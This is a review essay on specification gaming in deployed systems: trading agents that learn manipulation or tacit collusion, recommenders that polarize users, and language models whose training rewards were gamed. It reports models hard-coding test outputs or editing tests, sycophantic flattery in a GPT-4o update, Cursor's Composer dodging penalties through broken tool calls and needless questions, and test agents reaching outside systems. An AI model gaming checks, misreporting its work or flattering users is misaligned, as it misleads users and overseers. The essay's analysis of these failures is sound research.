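In *Learning Unfair Trading* (2015), Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard gave a simulated trader the option of spoofing. The trader moves around a small grid in a rising market, and each square represents a level of investment growth. Most moves lose the trader 1 point, and reaching the target square gains 1 point. One square is blocked because too few people want to trade, but a spoof order shifts the block. From one square, the trader can reach the target in two moves by spoofing or four by trading honestly.

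Spoofing was among the best moves in most squares. When the researchers raised its cost to 4.53 points to simulate a fine, it was no longer worthwhile in any square. It was still worthwhile in some squares when spoofs worked only half the time, or even one time in ten. The experiment is evidence only about the incentive to spoof. The trader didn't have to discover spoofing, because the researchers had included it among the available moves and computed the best moves from complete knowledge of the grid.

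Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, gave a trading program no strategies. The program traded one stock in a market with 900 simulated investors, and at each of 800 moments it could buy a share, sell a share or do nothing. A genetic algorithm tested 10,000 complete schedules of trades, judged them only by profit, kept the most profitable, recombined and altered them, and repeated this for 1,500 generations.

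In the winning schedule, the program bought heavily at the start, which pushed up the price. The simulated investors partly follow trends, so the price kept rising after the program slowed its buying. The program then sold its shares at a profit. This is close to a pump and dump, but it isn't spoofing, because all the program's orders were genuine.

Mizuta also ran the search on a fixed price history, as developers do when they test a program on past data. The program's trades couldn't move those prices, and it bought the stock while it was cheap. A firm that trains its program only on historical prices is therefore unlikely to end up with one that manipulates the market this way, which supports the view that gaming is rarer in deployment. This support is weaker if the firm refits the program every night, because recent prices include the market's response to the program's own trades.

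The result is fragile. Mizuta ran the experiment once, and every schedule faced the same investors making the same random choices, so the winning schedule was fitted to those choices and may not work against others. The investors' weight on past trends also came from a range 100 times as wide as the range for their weight on the stock's underlying value, which probably made the price easier to inflate.

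Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, used a reinforcement learner and prices that varied from run to run. In their model, buying or selling a quantity $v$ moves the price by

$$\theta\,\text{sign}(v)\,|v|^{\delta},$$

plus random noise, with $\delta = 0.1$. Buying a tenth of a share therefore raises the price by 79 percent as much as buying a whole one. The extra cost of trading quickly grows with the square of the quantity, so for a tenth of a share it is only 1 percent as high. A program can push the price up cheaply with many small purchases and then sell everything at the higher price.

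With the paper's settings, a program that buys $q$ shares at each of 20 steps and sells them all at the 21st has an expected profit of

$$0.021\,q^{1.1} - 0.126\,q^2.$$

At $q = 0.07$ this comes to about 0.0005, but at $q = 1$ the program loses 0.105, so the trick works only on a tiny scale. The learner found much the same schedule after 500 training runs. In 1,000 tests at low and medium volatility, it made a statistically significant average profit of 0.0005.

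At high volatility, neither the learner nor a program with full knowledge of the market made a significant profit. This was the setting that Tsaknaki and colleagues based on real data, from Microsoft's stock in 2018. So in the most realistic of the three markets, random price movements obscured any gain from manipulation.

The learner's reward was also odd. As printed, it is the price times the quantity bought, minus a trading cost, so it favors buying at each step whatever happens to the price later. When the researchers reversed the sign, the learner sold first. Since it also had to finish with no shares, the reward and the rules together probably produced much of the pattern that the paper presents as a discovery.

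Dharna and colleagues left out of their anecdotes a staged test in which a language model engaged in insider trading. The test is relevant to how language models act under instructions, but it is weak evidence about programs that learn to trade by maximizing profit.

### Collusion without communication

Trading programs can also profit by competing less with each other. The survey *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) traces this concern to a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues, in which programs set prices for competing sellers. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish any program that undercut the others, although they could not communicate.

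They used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of how much profit to expect from each action in each situation. After taking action $x$ in situation $s$ and earning a profit of $\pi$, a program updates one entry:

$$Q(s,x) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,x) + \alpha\left[\pi + \rho \max_{x'} Q(s',x')\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next situation, $\rho$ is the weight on future profit, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the latest experience. The formula has no term for competitors. The program usually takes the action with the highest entry and sometimes tries one at random.

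*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) applies the method to a simulated financial market. Each trading program receives an asset's true value and chooses how much of the asset to trade. Other traders buy and sell at random, and a market maker sets the price from the total flow of orders. Each program's reward is its own trading profit.

Suppose two programs trade the asset, which is worth 12 more than its usual price, and every unit they buy raises the price by 1. If they compete, each buys 4 units, the price rises by 8, and each makes 4 per unit, or 16 in total. If both hold back and buy 3, the price rises by only 6 and each makes 18. But if one buys 3, the other does best by buying 4.5, which earns it 20.25 and leaves the first with 13.5. Holding back is therefore more profitable than competing only if both programs do it, and each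 could earn more by buying more while the other holds back.

The programs learned to hold back anyway, in one of two ways. When there was little random trading, they used the last price as a signal. After a moderate price, which indicated that both had held back, they held back again. After a sharp price move, they traded aggressively for a while, so a program that stopped holding back lost future profits. This strategy also required many investors who traded without reacting to news about the asset, because otherwise prices revealed too little.

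When random trading was heavy, the programs avoided large orders because of a flaw in how they learned. If a program placed a large order just as the random traders were also buying, the price jumped and it lost money. It then lowered its estimate of the value of large orders and seldom placed them again, so the estimate stayed too low. If a large order happened to do well, the program raised its estimate, but it then kept placing large orders until the estimate fell to a realistic level, so only the underestimates lasted. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity" and acknowledge that it might not count as collusion in Calvano's terms. In both cases the market became less liquid and its prices less informative.

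Dou et al. (2025), an earlier version of the paper, calls the experiments a proof of concept and measures collusion by

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi_C - \pi_N}{\pi_M - \pi_N},$$

where $\pi_C$ is what the programs earn, $\pi_N$ is the competitive profit, and $\pi_M$ is the profit of a perfect cartel. In the example with two programs, a profit of 17 each would give 0.5. The baseline settings let a program try each action at random more than 1.3 million times on average before it stops exploring. No firm would pay for that much random trading in a live market, though it could do some of the training in a simulator.

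Newer methods need less experience. Frick's *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) studied two simulated sellers whose programs receive only market prices and their own profits. The programs could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, which is about five weeks if prices change every minute and nearly six years if they change every hour. In 36 percent of the simulations, the programs had learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. In the rest, at least one seller could still have gained by undercutting the other, so high prices may have been less stable.

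A similar result exists for market makers, who earn the spread between the prices at which they buy and sell. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites work by Cont and Xiong in which competing market makers learned to keep spreads wider than competition would allow.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion". He argues that collusion requires a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues say there was no agreement, communication or intent. His objection to the word is reasonable, but other traders still get worse prices. It is also doubtful that the behavior is specification gaming, since owners who wanted profit got it.

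### From simulated to real markets

Learning programs do trade in real markets. Dou and colleagues note that the US Securities and Exchange Commission recently approved a Nasdaq order type based on reinforcement learning, and that leading hedge funds are adopting AI. An exchange's use of a learning program to handle orders doesn't show that the program manipulates prices, and neither Mizuta nor Tsaknaki and colleagues connect their results to a deployed program. The study of German gasoline stations is closer to field evidence of collusion, but its economists didn't know what the pricing software was optimizing.

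The law may also keep such cases from coming to light. According to Dou and colleagues, antitrust enforcers look for communication or evidence of shared intent, and these programs have neither. Mizuta cites a similar argument from the legal scholar Gregory Scopino that, under US rules, someone who builds a trading program without intending it to manipulate the market may not be responsible if it does. If that is right, prosecutors have little reason to pursue such cases, and a lack of convictions would be weak evidence that deployed programs behave well.

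### Recommenders that change their users

The corresponding worry about recommenders is that they might change what people want, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. A recommender that learns by reinforcement to maximize clicks over a long period can serve a person's existing interests, but it can also gradually make the person more predictable, so that their clicks are easier to get.

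Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a program would learn to do this. Their simulated recommender shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and its reward is clicks. Its only input is how many posts it has shown from each source and how many the user clicked on. The user's opinions are not part of that input. They are represented by three probabilities, one for clicking on a post from each source. A strongly left-wing user, for example, starts with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 percent chance for each of the other two kinds.

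The simulation includes one rule about psychology, loosely based on research into polarization on social media. Seeing posts from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a maximum of 75 percent.

The recommender was trained by Q-learning on five kinds of users. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring their views from their reactions to left-wing and centrist posts. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half it showed them left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists, whom it couldn't polarize, got posts that suited their original preferences. The same phases appeared with users who weren't in its training.

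The recommender's gain depends on how strong the psychological effect is. Suppose each opposing post raised the strongly left-wing user's chance of clicking on a left-wing post by a tenth of its current value. Showing 30 left-wing posts would earn 12 clicks on average, while showing 7 right-wing posts and then 23 left-wing ones would earn about 18. If each opposing post raised the chance by only a fiftieth, the recommender would earn the most clicks by showing only left-wing posts.

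Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude alternative, which chose posts at random for the first third of the session and then used whichever source had done best. It did about as well as the trained recommender, and they find it worrying that training kept producing the manipulative strategy when a safer one was available. However, the alternative also polarized users a little, because it showed each of them about three opposing posts by chance.

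They used a simple version of Q-learning because it is guaranteed to approach the best strategy eventually. The much larger systems that companies use have no such guarantee and might never find the manipulative strategy, though they might find subtler ones.

Other researchers have studied the same incentive. According to Kasirzadeh and Evans, David Krueger and colleagues showed in 2020 how a learner can benefit from shifting the mix of its users or changing their preferences. In 2021 Micah Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, proposed penalizing recommenders for shifting preferences. One difficulty with such remedies is that people's preferences also change on their own. A recommender that sticks to a model of what a user originally liked will serve that user badly if they have since become interested in politics.

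#### Short and long horizons

The strongest reason to doubt that ordinary feeds choose posts in order to polarize users is that many don't optimize for long-term effects on users. X's published formula, for example, has no term for how a post will affect the user next month. A ranker trained only on immediate clicks would never rank a post with a 10 percent chance of a click above one with a 40 percent chance in order to polarize the user. It could still change people's opinions, but only as a side effect.

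Some deployed systems do optimize over a longer horizon, though. Twitter's notification system did, and Kasirzadeh and Evans cite Facebook's use of reinforcement learning in its products. Twitter's longer horizon led to fewer notifications, but the same kind of objective would also reward a system that made people more dependent on them.

A company can also introduce a long horizon through its A/B tests. Krueger and colleagues studied a training method in which several copies of a program learn at once and the more successful copies replace the others. Product teams do something similar when they keep whichever ranker leads to the most app use over several weeks. Even if each ranker predicts only the next click, this selection favors rankers that happen to change users in profitable ways. The effect is probably weak, since companies compare few versions and the differences are small.

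User tampering would be difficult to prove on a real platform. Kasirzadeh and Evans say a recommender exploits user tampering if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make if recommendations didn't affect users' preferences. In a simulation, a researcher can switch off that effect and retrain the recommender, but nobody can do that with real users. A company could search its logs for posts that its ranker predicted a user would ignore and that preceded a lasting rise in that user's engagement. That pattern would still be ambiguous, because recommenders also show people unpromising posts to learn their tastes.

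The strongest field evidence is probably the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, which suggests that a deployed feed can change its users' political views. But a ranker optimized only for the next reply could have had the same effect.

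## What developers have reported about deployed language models

Language models are the main exception to the scarcity of deployed cases. Since 2025, three companies that sell them have described unwanted behavior in their products and traced it, at least in part, to a reward they used in training.

Reports of this kind often merge three things. The first is gaming during training, as in the boat race, where the exploit raises a score and affects nobody outside the company. The second is carry-over, in which a model learns a habit during training and keeps it after deployment, although nothing rewards it any more. The third is gaming of a live signal, in which a developer trains a model on current users' reactions and the model exploits a flaw in how those reactions become a reward. This third type is the closest match to what a recommender trained on clicks might do, and it is reported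 least often.

### Code that only satisfies the tests

Developers train coding models partly on problems with automatic tests, and treat passing the tests as a proxy for writing a program that works. In February 2025, Anthropic described a flaw in this proxy in the system card for its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model (a report on the model's testing, published at launch). After several failed attempts at a general solution, the model sometimes wrote code that only returned the values the tests expected, or changed the tests itself. Anthropic traced this behavior to reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

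People who tried the model before launch missed the problem because it was rare in normal use and mostly appeared after repeated failures. Automated classifiers detected it in the training transcripts. Anthropic reduced the behavior before launch but did not eliminate it, and advised customers to watch for signs such as unexpected changes to test files. Anthropic knew when it released the model that the gaming had occurred during training and had carried over.

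Three months later, Anthropic published a table of comparative gaming rates in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each rate is the percentage of attempts that Anthropic's classifiers judged to be gaming.

| Tasks | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems on which Sonnet 3.7 had tended to cheat | 44 | 9 | 4 |
| Impossible tasks | 78 | 51 | 51 |
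| Impossible tasks, with an instruction not to cheat | 80 | 19 | 7 |
| One training environment | 54 | 15 | 13 |
| Another training environment | 4 | 2 | 2 |

In one of the impossible tasks, models had to write a program that calculates integrals. One of the four tests wrongly required 0.152621 instead of about 0.8427. Sonnet 3.7 wrote a correct program and then added special cases for all four tests. Opus 4 multiplied its correct answer by the ratio of the two numbers and mentioned at the end that the test seemed to be wrong. When told in the prompt not to cheat and to report faulty tests, Opus 4 left the program alone and reported the error.

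These figures don't measure how often the models cheat on customers' work, because Anthropic chose or built most of the tasks to provoke cheating. Rates also vary widely between tasks. The same model gamed 54 percent of attempts in one of the two training environments and 4 percent in the other. The figures are also hard to check. Anthropic first reported 5 percent for Opus 4 on impossible tasks with the instruction, then found an error and corrected the figure to 19 percent.

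### A reward for sounding nerdy

OpenAI has documented the carry-over of a trivial habit in unusual detail. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. A safety researcher had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins and asked colleagues to include them in a check of the model's verbal tics. The numbers didn't seem alarming, but the mentions became more common with GPT-5.4.

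At the time, users could choose a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. This personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses and 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, so goblins were about 78 times as common per response with the setting as without it. OpenAI then compared training outputs with and without mentions of the creatures for the same tasks. In 76.2 percent of the datasets it checked, the reward for sounding nerdy was higher for the outputs with creatures.

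OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI thinks later training spread the habit, because developers reuse some of a model's outputs as examples for it to imitate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting but mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did. Its training began before OpenAI found the cause, and many of its training examples mentioned goblins.

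An occasional mention of a goblin hardly makes an answer worse, so this case is weak evidence of specification gaming. It is much better evidence that a reward meant for one narrow use can change behavior across a whole product. OpenAI also took months to find the cause of the habit, even though anyone could measure it by counting a word.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case is more serious. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI published a short account of the problem on April 29 and a longer one on May 2.

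The longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the model is trained. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

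An invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has 30 percent of the weight, the honest reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.62. If it has 60 percent, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.68. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights. Its accounts also leave it unclear how new the signal was, because the shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of how OpenAI shapes its models.

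Before launch, the model did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, and the small group of users who got it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges its A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the test partly measured what the new reward had trained the model to obtain. A short test can also miss harm that builds slowly. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some of its expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway because users had responded well, and now calls this the wrong decision.

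OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many got sycophantic answers or acted on them.

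The intended objective is easier to establish here than for a social media feed. OpenAI's published Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Thumbs ratings are also a reasonable proxy, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. If OpenAI was right that the update was worse than the version it replaced, the case meets the definition that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed. But OpenAI changed several things at once and doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal as a control. Its account of the signal's role is therefore an early assessment rather than a measurement.

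The ratings came from live users, but neither account describes the model as continuing to learn from them after release. The case is therefore best classed as behavior carried over from training on a reward built from user feedback. Neither account calls it reward hacking. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as tailoring responses to the quirks of human evaluators without really improving the responses, which fits specification gaming, although the brief does not use that term.

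### Training on live users

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has reported the clearest gaming of a live signal. Its model Composer edits a programmer's code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor releases a version of the model, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model, checks it for regressions and releases the result. The cycle takes about five hours. Cursor adopted the method because a programmer's computer is fairly easy to simulate for training, but the programmer is hard to simulate.

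Cursor had already used live feedback to train Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions people accept or reject. In this respect, it is fairly similar to a recommender that learns from clicks.

Composer's first reported exploit involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so those examples could never earn a negative reward. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

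Suppose success earns 1 point, failure costs 1 point, and Composer succeeds with probability $p$. Its expected reward for an honest attempt is

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1,$$

while a broken call earns 0. Breaking the call therefore pays on every task where $p$ is below one half. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. In the example a broken call would then cost 1 point, so an honest attempt with any chance of success would be better.

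In a second, subtler exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't penalize asking too often. Staff noticed this in their monitoring and changed the reward. Without the change, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply.

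Both exploits fit even a narrow definition of gaming. The model learned them in training, no outsider was manipulating the system, and Cursor clearly wanted the code written. AI Beat's *The agent learns to dodge* (March 2026), which covered the account, also stresses that the exploits occurred in production with actual users. Cursor doesn't say how many people were affected or for how long.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users who need working code will object. The argument is plausible for broken tool calls, which stop the user's work. It is weaker for flattery, since the people who tried the GPT-4o update liked it. User reactions also help only if they affect the reward, and in both of Cursor's cases the reward had left out the relevant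 failure.

Cursor's A/B tests of Composer 1.5 suggest that its users benefited overall. Edits were 2.28 percent more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. An edit's survival is a better proxy for user benefit than a click, though a faulty edit can survive if nobody notices the fault.

### Laboratory tests of deployed models

Most published rates of specification gaming in language models come from tests that researchers built. For example, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner built eight settings, five of which don't involve coding, for *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026).

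In the sales setting, a model that is short of its quota can reach it only by recording an invalid sale. In the data-entry setting, one of the tasks is an empty file, and the model can invent an answer or report the gap. In the customer-service setting, the model has to give every customer a link for rating it, and the measure is

$$\max(0,\; o_{\text{hostile}} - o_{\text{friendly}}),$$

where $o$ is the share of conversations in which the model leaves out the link. If it does so with 30 percent of hostile customers and 10 percent of friendly ones, it scores 20 percent. No single conversation would reveal this behavior.

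All the leading models gamed at least some of the time in most settings. To find out whether training was responsible, the researchers compared four pairs of openly available models, before and after reinforcement learning that taught them to reason through problems. Gaming was more common after training in every pair, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. At those rates, a model that had gamed in 10 percent of attempts would do so in 13 to 27 percent after training. On average, the rate rose by 43 percent in non-coding settings and 301 percent in coding settings.

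The consistency across four pairs is fairly good evidence that gaming carries over to tasks the models had not trained on. But some of the increase may reflect greater skill, because before the extra training the models had trouble getting far enough in the harder settings to game them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also can't tell whether the models learned to exploit flawed rewards or acquired a general style of reasoning that leads to gaming.

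The paper calls this "deployment-time" gaming, meaning it happens after training. The models were in commercial or public use, but the customers, sales and emails were invented. The rate of gaming in real use depends on how often a model games when it has the chance and how often real tasks offer that chance. If a model games 40 percent of the time when it can, and one task in 200 gives it the chance, it will game 0.2 percent of tasks. The tests estimate only the first of these rates, and only for the opportunities their designers thought of.

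Test results also vary greatly among models and over time. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the startup Gray Swan tested newer models on 25 scenarios and found rates from 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. With a range this wide, it is risky to quote a single rate for language models, even in the laboratory.

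Researchers are sometimes too quick to draw conclusions about products from test results. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) call reward hacking a major problem in current production systems, but their data come from coding tasks with deliberately corrupted tests, which a model can pass only by cheating.

Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* reports that in 2026, agents under test also reached real outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. These incidents harmed outsiders, but the agents were working for a test score and had no customers, so the incidents don't show how often a product games its objective in routine use.

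### Why these cases came to light

People can read a language model's output and show it to others. Users shared examples of GPT-4o's flattery, and the programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that several journalists had already contacted him about it, calling it "a big story" (Willison, 2025). The update also reached everyone within two days, so people could compare the new version with the one they remembered, which they can't do with a personalized feed that changes a little every day.

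The tendency of OpenAI's models to mention goblins came to light partly because users could read the instructions in Codex, the company's coding app. They found an instruction for GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless they were relevant. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* suggests that OpenAI published its explanation because so many people were talking about the creatures.

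Users of coding agents have reported many problems. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents, mostly from public posts by programmers and other users, and labels 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering. A language model assigned the labels, and nobody verified the incidents. The collection doesn't include the number of tasks the agents performed, so readers can't calculate a rate from it. The reports do show that ordinary users can spot this kind of failure, perhaps because a programmer who asked for a working function can open the file and see that it only returns the expected answers.

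System cards give developers a regular place to report such behavior, even when no user has complained. Anthropic used classifiers to find the cheating in Claude 3.7 Sonnet before launch, and would probably have had little reason to publish a separate article about it. In the *Claude Opus 4.6 system card*, Anthropic still lists reward hacking among the subjects it investigates. Companies that run recommender systems have no equally established custom of reporting such behavior, although the law requires some of them to report on risks.

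Vocabulary also affects which cases are easy to find. Anthropic and Cursor both use the term "reward hacking", so a search for it finds their reports. Engineers who work on feeds tend to write about evaluation metrics instead, so the same search can miss their work. OpenAI explained the flattery and goblin cases without using the term, but both became widely known anyway, probably more because people could read the output than because of the terminology.

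These cases are also a selected sample, like the published failures of search engines and notification systems. Cursor loses customers if Composer avoids writing code, and its account of the exploits also advertises its training method. The GPT-4o update is a partial exception because OpenAI withdrew it despite good A/B results, but journalists were already working on the story by the time OpenAI explained why.

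## What leaks, court records and disclosure rules bring out

Leaked documents and court exhibits contain findings that a company didn't choose to publish, so they help test whether confidentiality hides cases of gaming. The largest leak came from Facebook in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former product manager there, gave internal documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Congress. News organizations reported on them that autumn.

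### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook announced that it was changing its News Feed ranking to favor posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people" (Mosseri, 2018, *Bringing People Closer Together*). Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on the site but to find that time more valuable. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report a second motive that Facebook publicized less. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually leave.

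The proxy was a points system called meaningful social interactions, or MSI, and Facebook organized the feed to produce as many points as possible.

| Interaction | Points in early 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 or 30 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that an RSVP earned 15 points, while Hagey and Horwitz report 30. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words, so an insult could earn as many points as a condolence of the same length. Facebook could then multiply the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

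Suppose interactions between friends keep their full value. A holiday photo with 20 likes from friends earns 20 points. A political post with four long comments from strangers earns 4 × 30 × 0.3 = 36 points, even if all four commenters are furious.

To set the weights, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, and used experiments to predict how feedback would affect people's own posting. But the team had little more than a month, and Metz quotes an outside researcher who noticed no mention in the internal note of a survey about the content of the posts or comments.

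MSI helped the business at first. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. Hagey and Horwitz say that time on the platform declined, but Metz cites an internal note from 2019 that recorded an increase in time spent looking at the feed. In the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users and found that many thought their feeds had become worse.

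In November 2018 a Facebook researcher circulated a memo titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?" Links to BuzzFeed articles got more clicks when the posts had more negative comments, and the researcher found the same pattern at other publishers among the 13 checked. The researcher warned that some publishers would profit from this while harming their readers. The following April, colleagues reported complaints from European political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 percent negative because of the new ranking.

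These memos are better evidence of what staff believed than of what MSI caused. Divisive subjects may attract both angry comments and clicks under any ranking. BuzzFeed, which had lost traffic, had a reason to blame the algorithm, as does any party that runs negative campaigns. Hagey and Horwitz also report that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43 percent, but the period measured began with the Catalan crisis of autumn 2017, before the ranking changed.

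#### The fixes and Facebook's reply

One proposed fix was to reduce "downstream MSI", a part of the algorithm that promoted a post if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. Early tests showed that doing this for political and health content also reduced false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending it. According to her notes, Zuckerberg was open to testing the extension but made its launch depend on MSI, the proxy it was meant to fix, saying Facebook wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

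The angry emoji was easier to fix. Facebook had cut its weight from 5 points to 1.5, and in September 2020 staff announced that it would soon drop to zero. They had asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable". Staff also planned to stop counting deleted comments and single-character comments. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

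Facebook disputed parts of this account. A spokesman denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, many of which had been growing for decades. A spokeswoman said that MSI wasn't a "sea change", because the feed had already used likes, comments and shares, and that Facebook had tested several versions before launch. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, used language close to that of specification gaming when he said that, "like any optimization", the ranking would get exploited in some ways. He said Facebook had a team to limit this.

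Facebook's meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric looks like a proxy failure when judged by the company's public aim, though publishers and political parties did much of the exploiting. It partly achieved the aim of reviving engagement.

Confidentiality kept the details of Facebook's ranking problem from the public for about three years. Staff had described the problem within a year of the launch, so weak detection doesn't explain the delay. Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, also complained to Facebook in autumn 2018 that the ranking wasn't rewarding content that led to meaningful interactions. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the case in 2021, but the 2024 copy of Krakovna's list still doesn't include it. Secrecy can't explain its absence after 2021, although the list had almost stopped growing by then.

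The leaked record is incomplete. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, includes 37 of the files but leaves out two parts of a series on the MSI metric because they contained sensitive information about the company. Not all of the published files describe failures. In a 2018 presentation called "Is Ranking Good?", an employee wrote that usage fell immediately wherever Facebook turned ranking off, but also thought ranking had made friendships on the site less meaningful.

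### Exhibits from the social media trials

Lawsuits have since made more documents public. Thousands of American plaintiffs, including school districts and local governments, accuse Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap of knowingly addicting children. The first case to reach trial, in Los Angeles in early 2026, concerned a 20-year-old woman who had used YouTube since age 6 and Instagram since age 11.

Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed jurors a list of "milestones" that projected average daily use of Instagram rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. The television station KQ2 reported on another document, in which Mosseri, by then head of Instagram, set himself a "stretch goal" of getting on track to pass TikTok in time spent. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) describes documents with goals for increasing the time that 10-year-olds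 spent on Instagram, which has a minimum age of 13. Someone at Meta had called the algorithm "absolutely tuned to maximize engagement in a maximally principle-less way", according to California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*.

Zuckerberg conceded that time spent had been a major goal. In a deposition for a New Mexico case, which Fortune (2026) reported, he said Meta had focused on other metrics for most of the past ten years. In Los Angeles he described time spent, the measure behind the 46-minute figure, as a way to compare Instagram with competitors, and said the company now aimed for "utility and value". Fortune (2026) also quotes his reason for thinking that use and value go together: "if something is valuable, people will use it more".

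That is an assumption about a proxy. It is reasonable for much of what people do on Instagram, but people may also use something more because they have trouble stopping. The exhibits are good evidence that Meta set or tracked targets for time, but poor evidence that a ranker gamed those targets, since more minutes may be just what Meta's managers wanted.

In March 2026 the jury found that Meta and YouTube were negligent in designing or operating their platforms and that the negligence was a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff, as Huamani and Ortutay report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. It awarded her $6 million. The companies had argued that their services can't be blamed for complex mental health problems, and Google told Good Morning America that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site. A judge refused to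 overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and Meta appealed in July.

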